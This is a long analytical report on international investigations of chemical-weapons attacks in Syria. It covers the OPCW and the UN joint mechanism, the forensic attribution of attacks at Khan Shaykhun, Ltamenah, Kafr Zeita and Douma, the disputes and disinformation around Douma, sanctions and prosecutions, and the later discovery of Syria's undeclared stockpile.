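Syria joined the CWC in the autumn of 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared a stockpile for destruction, though the declaration later proved incomplete. Reports of chlorine attacks on rebel-held villages followed within months. In April 2014, with Syria's consent, the OPCW's Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but not to identify who had.

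In May 2014 attackers bombed and shot at a convoy taking inspectors to the town of Kafr Zeita. After that the FFM often interviewed survivors in neighbouring countries and accepted samples that other people had collected. These samples were easier to challenge because no inspector had seen where they came from.

The UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) in August 2015 to take up the FFM's cases and name the attackers. Russia, Assad's main ally, voted for it. The JIM named a culprit in four of its first nine cases. It could not resolve the other five, including an alleged chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita in April 2014, where someone had removed the remains of the weapon before investigators could examine them.

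In 2013 the Council threatened enforcement measures if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria. In February 2017 France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed sanctions based on the JIM's findings, but Russia and China vetoed them.

The JIM ended that autumn after a dispute over its investigation of a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators reported, arguing that the Council should read the report before voting. Edmond Mulet, the head of the JIM, then told the Council that Syria was accountable for the sarin at Khan Shaykhun and Islamic State for a mustard attack at Umm Hawsh, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples collected by others. Both points were true and were reasons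 to treat particular pieces of evidence with caution, but they did not require closing the only body that could weigh that evidence. Russia vetoed two more drafts in November, and the mandate expired.

### The Investigation and Identification Team

No member has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 the United Kingdom and its allies called a special session of the CWC's members, who voted 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work a year later.

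The team establishes facts and has no judicial powers. As it explains in its fifth report, OPCW (2026), it cannot assign individual criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty. It cannot compel anyone to give evidence, and Assad's government refused to let it into the country. It may take up only cases in Syria where the FFM has found likely use and the JIM did not issue a report. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is usual for international fact-finding bodies and lower than a criminal court's. It passes its evidence to a UN office that prepares files for courts.

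The table combines the JIM's six attributions, as listed in SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*, with the seven the IIT had made by January 2026.

| Date | Place | Chemical | Held responsible | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | Chlorine | Government | JIM |
| 16 March 2015 | Qmenas | Chlorine | Government | JIM |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin | Chlorine | Government | JIM |
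| 21 August 2015 | Marea | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | JIM |
| 1 September 2015 | Marea | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | IIT |
| 16 September 2016 | Umm Hawsh | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | JIM |
| 1 October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | Chlorine | Government | IIT |
| 24 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Government | IIT |
| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Chlorine | Government | IIT |
| 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Government | IIT |
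| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | Government | JIM |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | Government | IIT |
| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | Government | IIT |

The list includes only the attacks that investigators could attribute, and there were certainly others. In OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), the Director-General announced a coming FFM report on 16 more alleged incidents. The list also shows that the team investigated more than one side. In the second Marea case, the IIT traced mustard shells to territory held by Islamic State and found that nobody else had the means, motive and capability, as recounted in Arab News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Daesh for 2015 Syria attack*.

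### How sarin samples pointed to the state's own production

The attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017 killed around 90 people. The FFM concluded that a large number of people had been exposed to "sarin or a sarin-like substance" (OPCW, 2017). Chemists then examined the substance's impurities to find out who had made it, since impurities reflect the maker's ingredients and methods.

One such impurity in Syria was hexamine, a common industrial chemical that the government used to neutralise acid in its sarin. Syria had declared a large quantity of it to the OPCW as part of its weapons programme.

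The Syrian government tested samples from the Khan Shaykhun crater in its own laboratory, and the OPCW had the material tested too. The results broadly agreed, according to al-bab (2017), a website on Middle Eastern politics. Both sets of tests found sarin, hexamine and a by-product of sarin production in the soil, and the latter two on metal from the crater. The agreement matters because Syria's defenders said that rebels might have tampered with the samples, yet the government's own chemists found the same substances. The Syrian foreign ministry nevertheless dismissed the OPCW's report.

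Hexamine alone would not prove much, because a trace in a bomb crater could also come from camping fuel or some explosives. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) describes a better test. Chemists compared the Khan Shaykhun sarin with a key ingredient from Syria's stockpile and found matching impurities, which reflected the particular way Syria had made that ingredient. They could make this comparison only because Syria had earlier handed over part of its hidden programme for destruction and the OPCW had kept samples.

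Impurities can show who made a chemical but not who released it. Rebels could in theory have captured government sarin, so investigators also needed evidence about the weapon and its delivery. The IIT combined this evidence in its first report, published in April 2020, on three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017. al-bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* summarises the findings. Su-22 jets from Shayrat airbase dropped sarin bombs on 24 March, affecting at least 16 people, and on 30 March, affecting at least 60. On 25 March a helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the village hospital. The bombs were of a type the Syrian air force possessed, and the sarin carried the chemical markers of the government's formula.

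The team also examined a theory that rebels had collected pieces of sarin bombs from an army test range and planted them. It found that the chemical bombs tested there had contained mustard agent, so rebels could not have collected pieces of sarin bombs from the range.

### Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016

Chlorine is harder to trace to a maker because factories around the world produce it for ordinary use. Attributing a chlorine attack therefore takes a lot of work, as it did at Kafr Zeita.

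In 2016 rebels held the town, which lies about 30 kilometres north of the city of Hama. At the end of August they had launched an offensive towards Hama, partly to draw government troops away from the battle for Aleppo. Syrian and Russian aircraft were bombing the area almost daily. Fighters used caves in a valley outside the town as command posts, and doctors ran a hospital in another cave about 300 metres away.

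According to witnesses, volunteers who tracked military aircraft warned of an approaching helicopter between 19:00 and 19:40 on 1 October. People heard it overhead and then heard something hit the ground without the loud blast of an ordinary bomb. At least 13 witnesses described a smell like chlorine cleaning products and said it came from a yellow gas cylinder. The IIT identified at least 62 people with symptoms consistent with chlorine exposure. At least 35 of them received hospital treatment, and nobody died. At least two air strikes hit the cave hospital the next day.

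At least 14 witnesses said they had seen a dark yellow cloud lit by the setting sun. But the sun had set at 18:16, and the first alert on social media appeared at 19:17, so the witnesses probably misremembered the light rather than the hour. Some gave their accounts about eight years later.

The FFM concluded in January 2022 that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon, and the IIT opened an investigation in March 2024. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, and consulted nine outside experts. After Assad fell, the new authorities offered full access, but poor security and logistical problems kept the team from visiting Kafr Zeita. Its experts thought a visit would add little after so much time and damage to the sites.

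### What the cylinder showed

The most important physical evidence was the cylinder, which the OPCW had held since April 2017. To link it to the attack six months earlier, investigators relied on witnesses and on photographs and videos from the following morning. A munitions specialist who examined it judged that it was the same object. It was stamped with its contents, chlorine, and its year of manufacture, 2001.

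In October 2024 the IIT took 12 samples from the cylinder: six of corroded steel, four of paint and two of brass from the broken valve. Laboratories found about seven times as much chloride in corrosion from the neck as in corrosion from the body. Rust that forms naturally so far from the sea contains almost no chloride. This pattern suggested that chlorine had escaped from the top of the cylinder.

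The paint gave a more specific result. Chemists commissioned by the team studied what reactive chlorine does to this kind of paint and identified a chlorinated fatty acid that could serve as a marker of exposure. Paint near the cylinder's neck contained 21 times as much of it as paint on the body. But bleach can produce the same compound, so the result did not rule out the possibility that someone had doused an empty cylinder with bleach.

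Investigators could distinguish chlorine gas from bleach and hydrochloric acid by its effect on the brass valve. A photograph taken about 15 hours after the attack shows that the valve's broken surface had turned red-brown. Yellow brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine gas strips out the zinc. The metal inside the valve remnant was 62 per cent copper, but its surface was about 95 per cent. A forensic laboratory then exposed new brass to different chemicals. Chlorine gas turned it a similar red-brown within 30 minutes, bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid produced only limited browning after a day.

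### Testing whether someone had staged the attack

Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons and said its opponents fabricated attacks. It also argued that releasing gas in an open valley would have served no military purpose, although the cylinder had landed beside ventilation openings above caves occupied by rebel fighters. The IIT turned the claim of fabrication into two scenarios it could test.

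In one scenario, someone brought an empty commercial cylinder to the valley and made it look like a weapon. They would have had to crush and rupture it without explosives, since the FFM's tests had found no explosive residue. They would also have had to reproduce the chemical traces in the steel, paint and brass, and make them decline correctly from the cylinder's neck to its body. The IIT thought this would take skilled chemists using several substances, and judged it highly unlikely.

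In the other scenario, the hoaxers used a cylinder left over from a real attack, which would already have carried the right traces. The colour of the valve counted against this. Photographs of a cylinder from Saraqib in 2018 show a red-brown valve within 12 hours and a visible layer of corrosion 14 days later. The bright surface at Kafr Zeita therefore pointed to very recent exposure, and the team knew of no other chlorine attack nearby at the right time. The argument is clever, but it depends heavily on the colours in photographs and on a comparison with one other cylinder.

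The weapon's design also makes a hoax less likely. Investigators found part of a metal cradle with a fin near the point of impact, and no one had documented a chlorine cylinder fitted in this way before. The same design turned up in later attacks that the IIT attributed to government forces. A hoaxer would more plausibly have copied a weapon that the government was already known for.

### The helicopter

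The damage to the cylinder showed that it had hit rocky ground at about 120 metres per second. Nothing in the valley was high enough for it to have fallen at that speed, and it was too large for any launcher known from the war. An expert simulated more than 40,000 drops from the air, and the results fitted a helicopter, or a plane flying unusually slowly and low. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and the rebels had no crewed aircraft.

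The team then examined the 13 airbases within range to work out where the helicopter could have come from. Rebels held six of them, and one was too close to the front line to be plausible. Satellite images showed suitable Mi-8/17 helicopters at four of the remaining six. At least five of the volunteers who had been tracking aircraft around Hama that evening said the helicopter had come from Hama airbase, and former pilots and military experts helped rule out the other bases.

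No document or picture shows the helicopter taking off. The IIT received recordings, supposedly of the pilot's radio traffic, but could not authenticate them. In September 2025 the new Syrian government handed over flight records for Hama on the day of the attack, which list no helicopter departure at the right time. Experts told the team that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records. That is plausible given how secretive the programme was, but on that reasoning the records could hardly have counted against the team's conclusion whatever they contained, so they are best treated as neutral.

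Russia also flew Mi-8/17 helicopters in Syria and controlled the airspace over Kafr Zeita jointly with the Syrian air force. The IIT found no sign that a Russian helicopter carried out the attack, and the Syrian air force had a record of dropping similar cylinders. The evidence that a helicopter dropped chlorine is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left from Hama, because the latter depends mainly on witnesses and on ruling out alternatives.

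The IIT found reasonable grounds to believe that the helicopter belonged to the Syrian air force and was operating under the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit. It also learned that the high command had given field commanders authority to use chlorine. But it could not establish who ordered this attack, and the public version of its report blacks out the commanders' names.

The attribution came more than nine years after the attack, partly because Assad's government obstructed the investigation. The rest of the delay came from dividing the work between two bodies. The IIT could not start until the FFM had finished, and the FFM's report alone took more than five years.

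### Did the OPCW have the power to name attackers?

Russia, Syria and some other governments argued that the 2018 vote was unlawful. In their view, the CWC gave the OPCW technical work, such as inspections and chemical analysis, and left judgments about a state's guilt to the Security Council. Giving the OPCW the power to attribute attacks would therefore require an amendment, which cannot be adopted if any member votes against it. These governments believed the majority had changed the terms that the minority had accepted.

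Supporters replied that the treaty already gave members what they needed. It requires the conference of all members to oversee the treaty's implementation and review compliance, a duty the 2018 decision cited. It also allows members to suspend the rights of a state that breaks the rules, which is hard to do fairly without first establishing what the state did. The treaty's rules for formal investigations of alleged use require inspectors to report anything that might identify a weapon's origin, including impurities in samples. The 2018 decision similarly told staff to report information "potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

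The reply is stronger on the law, but the rule about origins belongs to a formal procedure that no government has ever requested, and the FFM worked outside it. Still, gathering facts about an attack is very different from passing judgment on a state, and the IIT leaves that judgment to the members. Russia's appeal to the Security Council was also weak, because Russia had just used its veto there to end the JIM. If only the Council could name attackers, a permanent member could protect any ally from being named.

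The objection is stronger as a political warning. The OPCW had traditionally taken most decisions by consensus, and the vote on Syria divided its members. The vote also created an attribution team for Syria alone. Elsewhere, the Director-General can offer technical help to identify perpetrators only if the state where the attack happened asks for it.

### Penalties and prosecutions

The fastest responses came before international investigators had reached their conclusions. Three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase. It relied on its own intelligence, as the JIM did not name Syria as responsible until more than six months later. The United States also imposed sanctions on 271 employees of the Syrian government agency that ran the chemical weapons programme. American, British and French forces struck again in April 2018, after the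 Douma attack.

Government forces continued their attacks after the first strike, using chlorine at Saraqib and Douma the following year. None of the 13 attributed attacks came after the second strike. The second strike may have deterred further attacks, but by then the government was also winning the war and needed the weapons less. OPCW staff are still examining later allegations, including one from May 2019.

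The European Union has imposed sanctions on Assad-era officials and scientists for developing and using chemical weapons. After the Kafr Zeita report, its diplomatic service, the EEAS, issued a statement, *Syria* (2026), saying the EU was ready to consider more sanctions.

Within the OPCW, attribution led to a penalty in about a year. After the Ltamenah findings, the Executive Council demanded in July 2020 that Syria correct its declarations. Syria did not comply in time, and in April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation, according to Diplomat Magazine. Asharq Al-Awsat reported a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 193 members voted for the measure. The punishment was mild for a government that had survived ten years of war, though according to Newsday the OPCW had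 never before imposed such a sanction on a member.

The suspension of Syria's rights was supposed to last until the country had completed every step the Council had demanded. After Assad's fall, OPCW members relaxed that condition. They authorised the Executive Council to restore the rights in the light of "any progress made" and added that the decision set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). Qatar then proposed restoring the rights (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). The Council adopted the proposal by consensus on 9 July 2026, when Syria had amended its declaration but was only beginning to destroy the remaining weapons (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). Because the government had changed, keeping the sanction would mainly have punished Assad's opponents.

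Holding individuals responsible has been slower. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad over Ghouta in November 2023. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was a serving head of state when it was issued, and investigating judges issued a new one within days. Assad fled to Russia, which has shown no sign of extraditing him. Victims' groups have also filed criminal complaints in Germany and Sweden.

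Syria is now preparing its own trials. In October 2026 it reported giving the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old chemical weapons programme (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, Syrian state news agency). These documents might show who gave orders, which witnesses and chemistry rarely can. But as of July 2025 Syria had not passed the criminal laws that the CWC requires of its members. In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026) urges prosecutors to charge detainees with chemical weapons crimes only when they can identify a particular attack and have evidence for the charge. That will be difficult in cases like Kafr Zeita, where investigators spent almost two years without finding out who gave the order.

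## Douma: a contested finding and the campaign against it

Within hours of the attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, people around the world could watch videos of its victims. The town is about ten kilometres from Damascus and was the last part of eastern Ghouta still held by rebels after a five-year siege. Talks with Jaysh al-Islam, the Islamist group that controlled it, had broken down the day before, and heavy air strikes had resumed. On the evening of the attack, rescuers found dozens of bodies in a three-storey apartment block, some with foam around their mouths and noses. A yellow gas cylinder lay on the roof terrace with its nose in a hole in the concrete. A second lay about 400 metres away, on a bed in an empty flat with a hole in the ceiling.

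Jaysh al-Islam agreed to surrender the next morning. Government forces and Russian military police took over the town, so the accused government and its ally controlled the scene. On 14 April, before any inspector had seen the buildings, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets in response to the reported attack. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* notes that the OPCW's investigators could not visit until about two weeks after the incident. They reached the apartment block on 21 April and the second cylinder on 25 April. By then someone had turned the rooftop cylinder and removed most of the metal frame that had held it. The dead had already been buried, so the inspectors could not examine them.

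In March 2019, the FFM reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It thought it possible that the gas had come from the two cylinders. The National reported that the mission found no evidence of the nerve agents that some parties had alleged.

In January 2023 the IIT blamed the Syrian air force for the attack. Its third report, OPCW (2023), found that at least one air force helicopter, under the control of the Tiger Forces, took off from Dumayr airbase and dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The gas killed 43 people whom the team could name: 7 men, 17 women and 19 children. Flight observers had recorded no helicopters over Douma for more than an hour before 19:04, then at least five during the half-hour of the attack, and five had left Dumayr at times that matched. The team could not establish who gave the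 order, or whether one helicopter dropped both cylinders. The team never got into Douma, and in July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed the cylinders.

Some of the OPCW's own inspectors disputed the finding of a chemical attack, and their objections should be considered separately from the Russian and Syrian governments' claims.

### Could the cylinders have fallen from a helicopter?

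Ian Henderson, an engineer on the OPCW's staff, wrote an "Engineering Assessment" that leaked in May 2019. He concluded that there was "a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that they had come from aircraft. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) points out that Henderson wrote only of probabilities. But a group of academics who commented on the leak called it "beyond reasonable doubt" that someone had staged the attack.

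Henderson modelled a fall of at least 500 metres onto the roof terrace. From that height the cylinder should have gone through the concrete, but it stopped in the hole, so he inferred that someone had put it there. The IIT replied that he had given no reason for the 500-metre minimum. Its own experts calculated that a fall from about 175 metres would produce the right speed, roughly 55 metres per second, and a similar crater. This is a good answer because Henderson's result counts only against a high drop. The exact height remains unknown, since the cylinder may have struck a wall before it hit the floor.

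Russia objected that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns, for fear of ground fire. The IIT answered that the attack took place after sunset, amid heavy air traffic, and that the helicopters were capable of flying below that height. Neither Russia nor Syria gave it any flight records, so it could not check how high the helicopters had flown.

Henderson could not see how the bedroom cylinder, which was bent but had its valve intact, had passed through the hole in the roof, or how it had then landed on the bed, which was not under the hole. The IIT put the length of the cylinder and its frame at 167.5 centimetres before impact, slightly more than the 166-centimetre length of the hole, but the impact crushed the tail and shortened the assembly to about 150. To explain how the cylinder reached the bed, the team proposed that it lost most of its speed in the roof, hit the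 floor, turned over and bounced. Damage to a shower unit and to only the top of a wardrobe fits this account. However, the experts went no further than calling the bounce conceivable, and the experiments they commissioned tested the impact on the roof, not the movement inside the room.

Those experiments are more useful against the rival explanations. Only one building close enough to the bedroom was taller, and it rose at most about 16 metres above the damaged roof. A replica cylinder dropped from that height did not break through a replica roof. Breaking through required a speed of at least 50 metres per second, which meant a fall of about 140 metres or more. The IIT also thought it highly unlikely that anyone had carried two assemblies of nearly 300 kilograms up several flights of stairs under bombardment, but that weight assumes full cylinders, and a hoaxer could have used empty ones.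 The damage to the roofs and cylinders is better evidence, and it favours a drop from the air, though investigators can no longer test the cylinders themselves.

### The symptoms and the German toxicologists

In June 2018 Brendan Whelan, a veteran inspector who wrote the FFM's first draft report, and other OPCW staff travelled to Germany to consult military toxicologists about the videos and witness accounts. *Highly Protected* (Maté, 2026), a strongly partisan article on the dissenters' side, describes the advice using leaked documents. The toxicologists thought the victims had died too fast for chlorine to be the cause. They pointed to rapid, profuse foaming and to bodies lying in piles in the middle of two rooms, as if nobody had tried to escape. According to the then head of the OPCW's laboratory, they raised the possibility that the attack was staged.

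The FFM's final report did not mention this consultation, but it acknowledged that the team could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical without autopsies or samples from the dead. The case for chlorine therefore rested mainly on the samples from the buildings.

The IIT tried to explain the deaths with evidence that the German experts did not have. Two independent computer models of the apartment block showed gas pouring through the hole in the roof and down the stairwell. Escape from the third floor became almost impossible within about 20 seconds, and from the second within a minute. The gas reached lethal levels on all floors within three minutes. Many residents had been sheltering from ordinary bombs in the basement. Local advice in a chemical attack was to go up, because chlorine sinks, so some climbed towards the source, which accounts for the bodies on the stairs and landings.

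The IIT attributed the rapid deaths to the high concentration of chlorine, which it estimated to be at least 1,000 parts per million. It noted that more than 400 can kill within minutes. It said the foam came from the acids that chlorine forms in the body.

Maté objects that the IIT's toxicologist looked only at witness accounts and failed to address the foam. He is partly right. The report states that the toxicologist also reviewed videos and photographs, and it discusses the foam. But the conclusion it attributes to the toxicologist concerns the accounts of victims and medical staff, and the explanation of the foam is the team's own. The IIT also lists pinpoint pupils, a typical sign of nerve agents, among the signs seen on the victims but does not explain them separately. It does not explain the piles of bodies in the rooms either. The blood samples and other laboratory data supported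 exposure only to chlorine.

The IIT has a credible account of how chlorine could have killed so many people so quickly, but it has not answered the Germans directly, and the main text of its report never mentions them. The Germans' reasoning is public only through leaks, and the expert who reached the opposite view is anonymous, so it is hard for an outsider to judge between them.

### Chlorine gas or household bleach?

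The FFM had found compounds that form when chlorine reacts with materials such as wood and concrete. In a June 2018 email that WikiLeaks later published, Whelan objected that most of these compounds were present only in parts per billion and might have come from household bleach. The objection was reasonable at the time, because the FFM's term "reactive chlorine" covered bleach as well as chlorine gas.

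The IIT asked a chemist who had not worked on Douma before to distinguish traces of chlorine gas from traces of bleach. Concrete, wood and fabric contain phenols, a family of compounds to which chlorine atoms can attach. Bleach can attach three, but attaching a fourth takes a more reactive agent, and the chemist found no scientific record of bleach doing it. Laboratories found the compound with four chlorine atoms in concrete from the room under the roof cylinder, and in a pillow cover and wall paint near the cylinder on the bed. Certain wood preservatives also contain this compound, but always alongside one with five chlorine atoms, which was absent.

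A second test used conifer wood, in which chlorine gas produces a distinctive pair of compounds. Investigators found both in a water tank's support in the apartment block's basement and in the bed frame. To imitate this, a hoaxer would have needed to treat the wood with acid and bleach separately, rinsing it in between. Scientists did not generally know about this pair of compounds until the Douma investigation.

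The concentrations also followed the pattern expected if the chlorine came from the roof cylinder. The most heavily chlorinated compounds were close to the cylinder, while concrete from across the street contained only lightly chlorinated ones. A control sample from 20 metres along the street contained no reportable amount of these compounds.

The concrete with the four-atom compound is weaker evidence because a third party, not the OPCW, collected it the day after the attack, and a laboratory received it only in late July. But the FFM collected the pillow cover and paint samples itself, so the argument does not depend on the concrete. On Whelan's point about tiny quantities, the IIT compares exposure between samples but does not give the concentrations in its main text. It does report that a laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to chlorine again. The marker rose a hundredfold in the samples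 that had been least exposed but only fivefold in the most heavily exposed, which suggests that much of the available material in the latter had already reacted.

The chemical evidence makes a hoax with bleach very unlikely, but it cannot show how the chlorine reached the building. Someone could in principle have opened a chlorine cylinder on the roof and killed the people below. Only the evidence that the cylinder fell from the air counts against this possibility, so the engineering dispute matters more than the chemical one for deciding who was responsible.

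### What the OPCW left out

Whelan also complained about how the OPCW had handled its evidence. In Maté's account, Whelan's draft of June 2018 included the German assessment, and senior officials replaced it with a version that overstated the case for a chemical attack. Whelan protested and stopped its release. The OPCW published a more cautious interim report in July, and Whelan left the organisation soon afterwards. The final report, published in March 2019, omitted the German assessment.

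*Briefing note on the Final Report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, written by critics outside the OPCW, argues that the FFM considered no explanation other than a chemical attack. It also objects that the FFM merged witnesses' statements into a single account without discussing their discrepancies, and did not explain why it held new interviews in October 2018. The IIT later dealt with the first complaint by testing several staging scenarios. It acknowledged small differences between witnesses but did not describe them, and it did not explain the October interviews.

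The OPCW did respond to some criticism. In May 2019 it published written answers to Syria and Russia (both in OPCW 2019). Fernando Arias, its Director-General, said that Henderson's paper concerned who was responsible, which lay outside the FFM's mandate, and that Henderson had therefore been free to give it to the IIT. An OPCW inquiry in 2020 reported that Henderson had not belonged to the FFM and that Whelan had left before most of the analysis. These replies explain why the two men may not have had all the information, but not why the FFM left out the advice of toxicologists the OPCW had consulted, which was clearly within the FFM's mandate.

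Arias described the pair as people "who took matters into their own hands". But the Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW's attacks on Douma whistleblowers*, another partisan source, quotes an email from a third, unnamed former official who supported their complaints that evidence had been suppressed.

The OPCW punished Whelan for alleged breaches of confidentiality, and he appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international bodies. In 2026 the tribunal ordered the OPCW to withdraw its decision and pay damages. Whelan (2026) calls the result a correction and "not an absolute win". During the case the OPCW stated that the toxicologists' information "was not included in the Final Report". This statement confirms the omission but not the motive, although Maté presents it as a confession of censorship. The tribunal ruled only on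 how the OPCW had treated Whelan as an employee, so its decision does not establish how the people in Douma died.

### The staging claims

The Russian government denied the attack before any inspector had reached Douma. It was also denying responsibility for the Salisbury poisoning of the month before. On 9 April 2018 its defence ministry announced that its representatives had found no victims and no sign of chemical weapons. Within days the foreign minister claimed to have "irrefutable evidence" that the attack had been staged with the help of a foreign intelligence service. A Syrian official told a British broadcaster that the United Kingdom had helped to fake the attack.

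The two governments went on to claim variously that the victims were acting, or that armed groups had killed them elsewhere and brought in the bodies. They also said that hoaxers had splashed bleach or pesticide around and placed the cylinders by hand in old shell holes. Syria sent the FFM to a warehouse that it called a rebel chemical weapons site, where inspectors found a yellow cylinder, which they did not open, and chemicals for making explosives.

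Some of these claims contradict one another, such as the claims that nobody was hurt and that bodies were brought in. By May 2019 Russia no longer contested that the cylinders might have contained chlorine gas, and in 2021 Syria called them "two chlorine cylinders". Both still maintained that the attack was staged. A government may reasonably revise its view as evidence comes in, but neither gave the IIT any evidence for the new version when it asked.

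The IIT examined the claim that the dead had come from elsewhere. It saw no wounds on the bodies, and their stiffness in the early hours of 8 April indicated that they had died no more than 9 to 16 hours before. That range does not rule out deaths before the attack, since 16 hours earlier was around the middle of the previous day. The gas models and the positions of the bodies are stronger evidence that the victims died where rescuers found them.

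On 26 April 2018, the day after inspectors examined the second cylinder, Russia presented 17 people from Douma at a briefing in The Hague, including medical staff and an 11-year-old boy who had appeared in a video from the town's hospital. They said that patients had been suffering from smoke and dust, and that panic had spread when someone shouted about chemicals. Some of that may be true, as the IIT's toxicologist thought that dust from air strikes could explain mild breathing problems in the emergency room. But the effects of dust on hospital patients do not explain the 43 deaths in the apartment block about 200 metres away.

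Much of the campaign targeted the White Helmets, volunteer rescuers who worked in rebel-held areas and often filmed what they found. Their funding from Western governments made it easier to portray them as agents. Discrediting them also cast doubt on many other attacks in Syria, because investigators had relied on their footage and samples.

In 2022 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tried to measure the online side of this campaign. It studied 28 people, outlets and groups that it judged to be spreading disinformation about Syria. Between 2015 and 2021 they posted about 47,000 such tweets. About 19,000 of these were original posts, which other users shared more than 671,000 times. The main themes were the White Helmets, denial of chemical attacks and criticism of the OPCW. An advocacy group that supports the White Helmets commissioned the study, and the counts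 depend on what the researchers judged to be disinformation. The counts also don't measure how many readers believed the posts.

The leaks from the OPCW gave this campaign much better material than the governments had produced themselves, but that does not make the inspectors part of it. Henderson and Whelan raised specific, testable objections inside the organisation first, and the IIT had to do new work to answer some of them.

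### Witnesses after the fall of Assad

After Assad fell in December 2024, people in Douma could speak without fear of his security services. Two doctors and a nurse who had treated the wounded told the news agency AFP that the government had forced them to give false testimony to international investigators (Al-Monitor, 2024). Officials had summoned them to national security headquarters in Damascus. They told Mohammed al-Hanash, a surgeon, that they knew where his family was. Hassan Oyoun, an emergency doctor, recalled that his interrogator had a gun on the table (Energy Daily, 2024).

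Tawfik Diab, whose children died in the attack, gave a similar account in The World's *Survivors of Assad regime’s chemical attacks are demanding justice* (2025). He said that security forces took him away ten days later and that the government made him lie about what happened.

These witnesses now live under a government led by former rebels, so they may be under pressure to say that the attack happened. Their accounts are still believable, partly because the IIT reported in 2023, while Assad was in power, that several reliable sources had described threats against medical staff and rescuers. The new testimony undermines the earlier denials by people from the hospital. It adds little about the helicopter, which medical staff working indoors could not have identified.

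### Speed, proof and punishment

The videos quickly convinced most Western governments that a chemical attack had taken place, and they led to air strikes within a week. But they could not show what had killed the victims or who had released it. Once the strikes had taken place, a finding that no chemical attack had occurred would have discredited them. The dissenters suspect that this influenced the OPCW, and the timing gives them a reason to raise the question, but it does not prove that the OPCW was pressured.

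Visibility may have helped the attackers too. People with knowledge of the surrender talks told the IIT that civilian suffering after the attack, together with threats of further shelling, played a key role in Jaysh al-Islam's decision to give up. A force that uses gas to frighten a town into surrender needs the town to know about it, but can still avoid punishment if there is enough doubt abroad.

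Attributing the attack took almost five years. Arias presented the IIT's finding to the Security Council in February 2023 (UN News, *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*). Russia had already blocked efforts there to order an International Criminal Court investigation in Syria, and according to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack*, justice remained a long way off. In June 2025, more than seven years after the attack, survivors in Douma told The World they had received no compensation.

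## Syria's undeclared stockpile, suspected from 2014 and found in 2026

While some OPCW staff investigated chemical attacks in Syria, others tried to establish whether its government had given up all its chemical weapons. They began to find gaps in the government's account in 2014. In May 2026, seventeen months after Assad fell, an OPCW team found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that his government had never declared.

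### The deal of September 2013

Syria built its arsenal over several decades, largely to deter Israel. It had not joined the CWC, so owning the weapons broke no treaty. After the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, the United States prepared air strikes against Assad's government. On 9 September the American secretary of state, John Kerry, told a reporter that Assad could avoid the strikes by handing over all his chemical weapons, but that he did not expect this to happen. Russia took up the idea the same day, and Syria agreed under American and Russian pressure (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Syria joined the CWC on 14 September, and the treaty took effect for it on 14 October.

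On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set a timetable for destroying the weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed it the same day in resolution 2118, which required Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site and to anyone they had reason to interview. The Executive Council also told inspectors to visit any site that another member state linked to the programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. Syria had formally accepted something close to a challenge inspection, a procedure no government has ever requested. But inspectors still needed visas, escorts and safe roads, and the Syrian government controlled most of these.

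The resolution threatened measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force, if Syria did not comply. But imposing them would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

### What Syria declared and destroyed

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients for nerve agents rather than finished agents, and more than 1,200 empty munitions. It eventually declared 26 locations and 27 production facilities. By the end of October 2013, inspectors had confirmed that Syria had disabled its declared production and filling equipment. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the most dangerous chemicals out of the port of Latakia between January and June 2014, several months late. A specially equipped American ship neutralised some of them at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States dealt with the rest.

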